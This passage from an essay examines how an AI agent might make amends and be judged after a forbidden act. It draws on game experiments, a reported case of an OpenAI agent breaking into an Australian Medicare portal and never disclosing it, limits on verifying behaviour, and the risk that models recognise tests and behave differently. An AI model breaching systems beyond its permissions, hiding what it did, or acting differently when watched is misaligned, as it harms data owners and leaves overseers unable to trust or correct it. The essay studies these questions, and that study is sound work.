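People tend to find an apology more sincere when the person apologising gives something up, but payment would be a poor sign of sincerity in Claude. When Claude paid after defecting alone, both copies of the model cooperated in 3 of 14 games, compared with 9 of 16 when it apologised without paying. Gemini's payments look more useful. After defecting alone, it made 22 unpaid apologies and cooperated after all of them, but the other copy defected in 18 of those games. Both copies cooperated after all eight of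 its paid apologies. Since Gemini chose when to pay, the games may have differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the payments caused the cooperation.

The payments also look small by Nozick's standard. If the defector had cooperated, the other copy's penalty would have been 2 instead of 10 in two versions and 5 instead of 10 in the third, so full compensation would be 8 points in the first two and 5 in the third. No model paid more than 5 on average. One Gemini copy that paid 5 explained that it was sharing the penalty equally, which would be fair if both had simply had bad luck, but is too little from someone who caused the penalty.

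The experiment has serious limits as a test of amends. Each model played only against itself, so the experiment doesn't show how GPT-5.5 would respond to an apology from Mistral. The models were also apologising for choices that the researchers had made up, and defecting in a game like this isn't a forbidden act. The penalty points affected nothing after the game, so accepting a penalty only changed a number in the next prompt. Only one more round followed, which gave the models very little time to show that they had reformed.

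Ufeoshi and colleagues make no claim about whether any model was sincere. But they found that the same apology was a good sign from one model and a bad sign from another, which gives a judge a practical reason to look at each model's behaviour separately.

### Who pays when the agent owns nothing

Outside a game, the software agent has nothing of its own to pay with. The company could give it a bank account and let it compensate people whose files it opens, but the money would still be the company's, as if the treasurer had used the club's fund to compensate someone she had injured.

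The software agent can make other kinds of amends. It can delete its copies, restore files it has changed, tell the owner exactly what it opened, and help fix the weakness that let it in. Telling the owner is probably the most valuable of these, because otherwise nobody might know that anything needed repair.

The company's payment settles what the owner is owed for the lost privacy, just as the treasurer's brother could settle the club's financial loss. Unlike the brother, the company probably has a duty to pay, because it chose to run the software agent, profits from the agent's work and could have kept it away from the files. The payment therefore mostly settles the company's own debt rather than the agent's.

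When we judge the software agent, then, the payment should count only as far as the software agent helped bring it about. If it reported the breach and the company paid as a result, it deserves some of the credit. If the company discovered the breach by accident and paid, the owner is just as well off, but the payment is no evidence in the software agent's favor.

Apologies are even harder to make for someone else. Parents whose son has broken a neighbour's window can apologise for not watching him and say they are sorry about the window, but they can't feel remorse in his place. If the boy is two, nobody minds, because nobody thinks he did anything forbidden, but if he is seventeen, the neighbour will want him to apologise himself.

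### OpenAI's apology to Australia

A real case arose in June 2026, when OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was using an unreleased model to research spending on medicines in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline, based largely on documents that a minister later released to parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence of access to patient records.

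OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of runs. On 10 September, it emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency in charge of the portal, provides for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff saw the email about 36 hours later, and the Prime Minister's office heard about the breach after nine days, so the government caused some of the delay.

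OpenAI's email said that a model had "identified a way" to make the server carry out instructions. It recommended that the agency investigate the vulnerability and ended with "Best", as TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government wishing it the ‘best’* reported. The email reads as if OpenAI had only noticed the vulnerability, although its own agent had just accessed the server.

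Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public in late September. On 29 September, OpenAI apologised for the incident and for its response, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). A week later, OpenAI's chief strategy officer Jason Kwon told a parliamentary hearing in Sydney, "Our response here was not good enough."

He promised that OpenAI would notify those affected immediately, review its agents' testing back to November 2025 and monitor new models more closely during training, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reported. By then, OpenAI was spending more than US$500,000 a day on reviewing data about attacks by its agents, according to The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe* (2026). This money paid for an investigation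 rather than compensation.

Kwon's apology does well on Gill's list. He admitted what had happened, accepted that OpenAI should have handled its responsibilities better, said it was sorry, and described how it would avoid a repeat. OpenAI had the standing to apologise for all of this because it had trained the model without the safeguards it uses for public products and had taken about a month to tell anyone outside the company.

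None of this was an apology from the agent. As far as anyone has reported, the agent never told OpenAI what it had done, and OpenAI found out by searching its own records. On this evidence, the invented software agent, which reported its breach, did more to make amends than the real one.

The Australian government's later decisions also focus on the companies. On 10 November, it accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, including mandatory reporting of such incidents and a new regulator that can impose significant penalties. Ministers are considering making it a crime to fail to prevent serious misconduct by an AI system. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent had broken no existing law and that the police had not opened an investigation, because nobody had formally reported a crime. OpenAI seems unlikely to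 face any consequences.

The apologies didn't change the government's view of what OpenAI had done. In November, the government still called the incident unacceptable and the disclosure inadequate, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). This is reasonable, since apologizing after the disclosure couldn't make the disclosure any earlier.

There is some evidence that OpenAI has changed. Kwon told the hearing that an alarm now goes off if a model uses the internet in an unexpected way during tests, and that this let OpenAI tell the government of New South Wales about another unauthorised access within 48 hours. That is much better than a month, and stronger evidence of change than another apology. But OpenAI's agents had attacked the technology company Hugging Face in July, so OpenAI was already under close scrutiny, which gave it strong reasons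 to report promptly. Its prompt report therefore doesn't clearly pass Maimonides' test.

### Retraining and new versions

An alarm changes the agent's surroundings but not the agent. Similarly, a club that hires an auditor may stop its treasurer from stealing without making her more honest. Retraining goes further because it changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. If it works, the software agent may lose whatever disposition led it to open the folder.

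Most retraining is like slipping Petra's pill into her coffee, because the developer alone decides on the change. If reform means changing because one sees that the act was wrong, such retraining is not reform, however well the model behaves afterwards.

The software agent could play a larger part in the change. Suppose it reports the breach, correctly explains how its reasoning went wrong, and proposes examples that its developer then uses to retrain it. This is closer to Petra taking the pill because she was horrified by what she had done. A sceptic could reply that the developer had earlier trained the agent to produce such reports. That may be true, but parents also teach their children to own up, and we don't usually think this makes a child's confession worthless.

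A judge who uses the present-character rule can leave this question open. She needs to know whether the software agent would open private files now, and the history of its good dispositions matters only as evidence that they are real and will last. Anyone deciding how much blame the agent still deserves will find the question harder to avoid.

If the changes are large enough, there may be no single agent that could have reformed. Light retraining usually leaves most of a model's knowledge and habits in place, so by Parfit's standard the old and new versions would have plenty of connections. But if a company trains a completely new model on different data and sells it under the old name, that model is like a new treasurer who has taken over the old one's office. Many new versions fall in between, and a judge can't tell where from the version number.

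Software can also run as thousands of copies, which complicates the idea of a record. Suppose one copy opened the folder while the others were answering emails. The others did nothing forbidden, so they could all pass under the clean-record rule. But all the copies have the same weights, and if they also have the same instructions, the others would probably have done the same thing in the same situation. Under the present-character rule, all the copies should therefore pass or fail together. Even if software can apologise, the copy that opened the folder may have stopped running before it could do so.

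Whether a new version inherits the old one's record depends on what the judge wants the record for. If she wants evidence about dispositions, the record applies to every copy and version that probably shares the relevant disposition, and she should assume that a retrained version does until tests show otherwise. If she wants to know who still owes the owner money, the answer is the company, however many versions it has replaced. If she is deciding about blame, Khoury and Matheson's account would make a new version blameworthy only to the extent that it keeps the traits that led to the act. The new version wouldn't have to remember the act, just as Fred doesn't have to remember his theft to be blameworthy for it.

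A judge has good reason to presume that the record carries over, because a company can easily rename a model. If a new name were enough to clear the record, the company would have little reason to change anything else. But the presumption shouldn't be permanent, since it would be unfair to hold the copied files against a model that shares only a brand with the old one. The company knows what it changed, so it should have to show that those changes make a repeat unlikely.

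## Checking an artificial agent against the chosen rule

Suppose the software agent ran 1,000 times last month and opened the folder of private files in two of those runs. Both times it reported the breach and deleted its copies the same day, and the company paid the owner ten days later. The company has since retrained the agent. A judge who has chosen a rule must find out whether the retrained agent satisfies it. She can look at the agent's record, read its program or test it, and how much she learns from each depends on the rule.

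### What a record can show

An agent's record covers only what it has done so far, but the word "always" in the clean-record rule and the repair rule also covers what it will do later. One forbidden act is enough to break the clean-record rule, but a clean record so far can't show that the agent will always keep the rule. Under a repair rule with no deadline, the judge can't be sure that the agent has failed either, because an agent that still has its copies might delete them tomorrow.

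Computer scientists call the first kind of requirement a safety property and the second a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider formally defined liveness in *Defining Liveness* (1985). They describe a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as a set of such sequences.

- With a *safety* property, every sequence that fails does so by some identifiable point, after which no continuation could put it right.
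- With a *liveness* property, no finite beginning is beyond remedy, because some continuation would always satisfy the property.

"Safety" is a technical term here, and a safety property need not have anything to do with harm. For example, "never print the letter q" is a safety property. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport explains in *Liveness* that if a run breaks a safety property, you can tell from a finite portion of the run.

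The clean-record rule is a safety property. The repair rule without a deadline is what Alpern and Schneider call a leads-to property, in which any event of one type is eventually followed by an event of another. Their example is a system that eventually answers every request. A leads-to property is a liveness property provided that the second event is possible, but repair may not always be possible. If the agent destroyed the only copy of some letters from the owner's late father, it might have no adequate way to repair the loss, and the repair rule would then treat that act just as the clean-record rule does.

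Adding a deadline turns the repair rule into a safety property. If the owner must have the payment within seven days, the judge can check on the eighth day whether the agent has failed. The company took ten days, so the agent fails a seven-day rule but passes a fourteen-day one, at least for these two breaches. Once the agent misses the deadline, its failure is permanent. Paying on day ten instead of day one hundred can't improve its classification, so the rule no longer gives it a reason to hurry.

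Some rules combine the two types. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Suppose a rule allows an agent two forbidden acts but requires it to repair both eventually. A third forbidden act would show that the agent had failed, but the judge might have to wait forever to find out whether the agent would repair the second.

Even when the repair rule sets no deadline, the wait for a repair often ends in practice because the agent stops running. If the company shuts the agent down for good while its copies are still on a disk, the agent has failed the rule.

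The balance rule and the present-character rule are about the agent at the time of judgement, so the judge doesn't have to wait until the end of the agent's life.

### Reading the program

If a record can't show that an agent will always comply, its program may not settle the question either. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann prove that no general method can settle it for every robot, even if an observer has the robot's whole program and can watch it for any finite period, which is more access than most buyers will have. Their robots repeat a cycle of sensing their surroundings, planning an action and carrying it out, and each cycle ends in finite time.

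Their result covers *non-trivial* properties. Roughly, a property is non-trivial if some robot always satisfies it but would sometimes break it if we swapped some of its actions for others while it was running. Never opening private files is non-trivial because we can take a robot that never opens them and replace its instruction to skip them with an instruction to open them.

The proof uses the halting problem, the problem of telling whether a program will eventually finish or run forever. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) includes a short proof that no program can solve it in every case. Suppose a program A could. We could then write a second program that takes any program's text, uses A to check whether that program would finish if given its own text as input, and then runs forever if A answers yes and stops if A answers no. When we give the second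 program its own text, it does the opposite of what A predicts, so A is wrong.

Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann show that no algorithm can tell whether any given robot always behaves well. They give a well-behaved robot a calculation to run in the background, 100 steps per cycle, and make the robot switch to bad behaviour if the calculation finishes. The robot therefore always behaves well if and only if the calculation never finishes. An algorithm that could check this for every robot would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

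This proof assumes that the robot never runs out of memory, because an endless calculation may need more and more of it. A second proof works for robots with limited memory and concerns a checker that predicts whether the next instruction one robot sends another will be ethical. Suppose a robot has to advise another robot which way to steer in an emergency, and only "go left" is ethical. When the first robot meets a copy of itself in this situation, it asks the checker what a robot with its program will say and then says the opposite, so the checker is wrong whichever answer it gives.

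This second proof assumes that the robot can consult the checker, but not that the checker is a computer program. A judge could avoid this trick by keeping her checker away from the robot, although if the checker were a program, someone could build a copy into the robot.

Testing doesn't provide a guarantee either. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen imagine a tester who has the robot's program, puts the robot in situations of her choice and then announces a verdict. They assume that her verdict won't depend on which situations she picks, and that the robot can see how the test is going. Suppose the rule forbids opening private files, and the robot is programmed to do nothing until the test is over. If she approves it, it starts opening files, and if she rejects it, it stays idle forever, so her verdict is wrong in both cases.

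### What the result leaves possible

These proofs rule out a method that is right about *every* robot, but a judge usually has only one robot to check, and she may be able to prove that it is safe. If a software agent's program has no command that opens files, and nobody can add one, the agent won't open the folder. Englert and colleagues make the same point about the halting problem, where some programs that always finish are easy to recognise, such as those without certain types of loop.

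van Leeuwen and Wiedermann suggest limiting the programs that people are allowed to use if they want to verify ethical or legal behaviour. The question also becomes decidable if both the robot's behaviour and the rule are simple enough to describe with finite-state automata, which have a fixed number of internal states. An agent that runs on a language model is very far from simple. Its memory is limited, so the first proof doesn't strictly apply, but nobody can find the line of code in which it decides whether to open a folder, because its decisions come from billions of weights.

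Englert and colleagues describe a villain who may be making amends. She once tried to send a trolley towards some workmen, but she has apparently repented, and has written software to control the railway switch. She hands over the source code. A robot guard must release her if the software will never direct a train onto a closed track, and must otherwise keep her in custody. No algorithm can decide this correctly for every program she might have written, even if she truthfully promises that her software always runs quickly.

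The guard could ask her for a simpler program whose safety it can prove, rather than lock her up or take her word for it. If she has really repented, she has a good reason to write one, because the workmen are entitled to more than her assurance after what she did. Similarly, a developer whose agent has opened private files could replace it with one that is easier to check.

### Whether a repair rule escapes

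A repair rule doesn't seem to avoid the impossibility result, even though it lets a robot that starts to misbehave make up for it. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen call a property of a robot's whole endless record non-trivial if some robots have it and others don't. The repair rule meets this condition. A robot that never does anything forbidden satisfies the rule, while one that opens the folder once and never does anything about it does not.

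The property must also be what they call *regular*, which involves two conditions about idleness. The first is that if a record breaks the rule, putting a period of idleness in front of it doesn't help. This is true of the repair rule, since an idle hour before the breach doesn't repair the breach. The second is that if a robot breaks the rule by idling forever, nothing it did beforehand can change that. A robot that idles forever has nothing to repair, so this condition can't fail. (The argument assumes that idleness is never forbidden. A robot lifeguard would need more careful treatment.)

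So the repair rule doesn't avoid this problem, with or without a deadline. This is an inference, because Wiedermann and van Leeuwen don't discuss repair. The robot that causes the problem would repair every breach until its background calculation finished, and then open the folder and keep the copies. With a deadline, the judge would know when this robot had failed, but the deadline wouldn't help her predict the failure.

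The impossibility only affects predictions like this. To find out whether the agent has repaired the two breaches already on its record, the judge can look for the copies and ask the owner about the payment.

### Whether requiring regret would help

Fox's distinction between what a machine does and how it does it matters here because of Rice's theorem, a result about computer programs that Fox adapts to traits of machines. If a trait depends only on what machines compute, and some machines have it while others don't, no algorithm can decide for every machine whether it has that trait. The theorem doesn't cover traits that depend on how a machine works, and some of these are easy to check. For example, an algorithm can count a machine's internal states to check whether it has exactly twelve.

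Fox suspects that Rice's theorem doesn't cover being moral, because a moral machine has to be reasonably quick. He imagines an autonomous bus with twenty schoolchildren aboard. It has less than a second to choose between driving off a bluff, hitting a cyclist and colliding with a car full of elderly people. A machine that took an hour to find the best choice would be no use, even if it gave the same answer as a faster one. If he is right, it follows only that Rice's theorem can't settle whether morality is decidable.

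The same reasoning may apply to regret, although this is an inference from Fox's theorem. Suppose a judge calls an agent ethical only if it always behaves well from now on and regrets its past breaches, and she takes regret to be an inner process that registers a breach as wrong. If two agents could give identical outputs while only one had this process, her rule would depend on how an agent works, and Rice's theorem wouldn't apply to it.

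That doesn't make her rule decidable. Fox gives the example of machines that both have a particular number of states and finish on every input. This trait depends on how a machine works, but an algorithm that could check it for every number of states would solve the halting problem. To find out whether a machine always finishes, we could count its states and then use the algorithm to check whether it has that many states and always finishes.

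A similar argument works for regret if engineers can add the inner process to any program without changing its outputs. If the judge had an algorithm for applying her rule, she could test whether any program always behaves well by adding the regret process to it and running the algorithm on the result. The program would pass if it always behaved well and fail otherwise. But by Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide this for every program, so she can't have an algorithm for her rule either.

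If regret necessarily changes what an agent does, engineers can't add it without changing the outputs, so this argument fails and the question is open. Even then, there is no reason to expect a rule that requires regret to be easier to check, because the judge would have to find the regret as well as predict the behaviour.

### Testing the retrained agent

A judge who can't prove that the agent will never open the folder can still estimate how often it does. Before retraining, the agent opened it in 2 of 1,000 runs, or 0.2%. Suppose the company now runs the retrained agent 300 times and it never opens the folder. This is weak evidence that retraining worked, because an agent that still had the 0.2% rate would have about a 55% chance (0.998³⁰⁰) of producing the same result.

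| Clean runs in a row | Chance of this if the rate is still 0.2% | 95% upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 55% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 14% | 0.3% |
| 1,500 | 5% | 0.2% |
| 3,500 | 0.1% | 0.09% |

The upper bound in the last column is the breach rate at which an agent would have only a 5% chance of completing that many runs without a breach. After 300 clean runs, the bound is five times the old rate. The judge needs about 1,500 clean runs to bring it down to 0.2%.

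Even 1,500 runs without a breach wouldn't show that the retraining worked, because the earlier breach rate is estimated from only two breaches. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02% to 0.7%. If the true rate had been 0.05%, an unchanged agent would complete 1,500 runs without a breach about 47% of the time.

The judge can also directly compare the runs before and after retraining. With 1,500 clean runs after retraining, there are two breaches in 2,500 runs. If retraining made no difference, each breach was equally likely to occur in any run, and the chance that both would fall in the first 1,000 is 16%. She would need about 3,500 clean runs after retraining to bring this chance below 5%.

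All these figures assume that the runs are independent, that someone notices every breach, and that the tests are like the agent's ordinary work. If the company repeats each of fifteen tasks 100 times, it may learn little more from the 1,500 runs than it would from fifteen. If the agent opens the folder only when it is stuck on a difficult task, the company will learn almost nothing from a thousand easy ones. The agent should face the same temptation again, as Maimonides' penitent had to.

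It is hard to make tests look like ordinary work, because models can sometimes tell the difference. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them which were which. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect sorter scores 1. People scored 0.92. Newer models may well do better.

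A model may recognise a test without behaving differently in it. But if the software agent does behave differently, its 3,500 clean runs mainly show how it behaves when it thinks someone is checking. More tests of the same sort would only measure more precisely how often it breaks the rule under those conditions, not how often it does so in real work. The company would do better to put a decoy folder among the files the agent meets in its real work and record whether the agent opens it. The decoy would have to look real, because an agent could learn to recognise decoys too.

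### The verdict on the software agent

Suppose the retrained agent gets through 3,500 varied runs without opening the folder, including some in its real work, and nobody finds any sign that it recognised the tests. Suppose also that software can do something forbidden, and that the old version's record carries over to the new one. The rules then give these verdicts:

| Rule | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
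| Clean record | Fails | It opened the folder twice |
| Repair, no deadline | Passes so far | It deleted its copies, and its reports led the company to pay |
| Repair within 7 days | Fails | The owner waited ten days for the payment |
| Repair within 14 days | Passes so far | It completed everything by day ten |
| Balance | Probably passes | The payments and its useful work probably outweigh the harm |
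| Present character | Probably passes | It left the folder alone when it could have opened it |
| Repair (no deadline) and present character | Probably passes | It meets both requirements on this evidence |

The seven-day verdict seems unfair to the agent, which did everything it could on the first day and then had to wait for the company to pay. If the judge wants a short deadline, she should apply it to the report and the deletion, and hold the company responsible for the late payment.

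The pass under the balance rule means little, because the agent's other 998 runs may have earned it enough credit before it repaired anything.

The judge's verdict on the agent's present character depends on how low its rate of breaches has to be. The old agent behaved well in 99.8% of its runs, which is not enough, since a treasurer who stole from the fund on two days out of 1,000 would not be honest. The judge also cannot require a rate of zero, because no number of clean runs would establish it. She could reasonably accept a higher upper bound on the breach rate for a folder of holiday photos than for a folder of medical records.

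The combined rule seems the best of these, for the same reasons as in the treasurer's case. Under that rule, the judge could call the agent "ethical, with two repaired breaches". After only 300 clean runs, she should have said she didn't know yet.

### Whether to go on using it

The verdict also doesn't determine whether the company should keep using the agent. If the agent ran 10,000 times a day and its true rate were 0.09%, which the test results don't rule out, it would open the folder about nine times a day. For medical records, that would be far too often, even if a prompt report and a generous payment followed every breach.

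The company could also take away the agent's access to the folder and then use the agent for other work, even if the agent failed every rule in the table.

Replacing the agent might not make the files any safer. Suppose the company could buy a new agent that has completed 50 runs without a breach. The new agent passes the clean-record rule so far, while the retrained one can never pass it because it has already opened private files twice. But the company has much better evidence about the retrained agent, because the 95% upper bound on its breach rate is 0.09%, compared with almost 6% for the new one.
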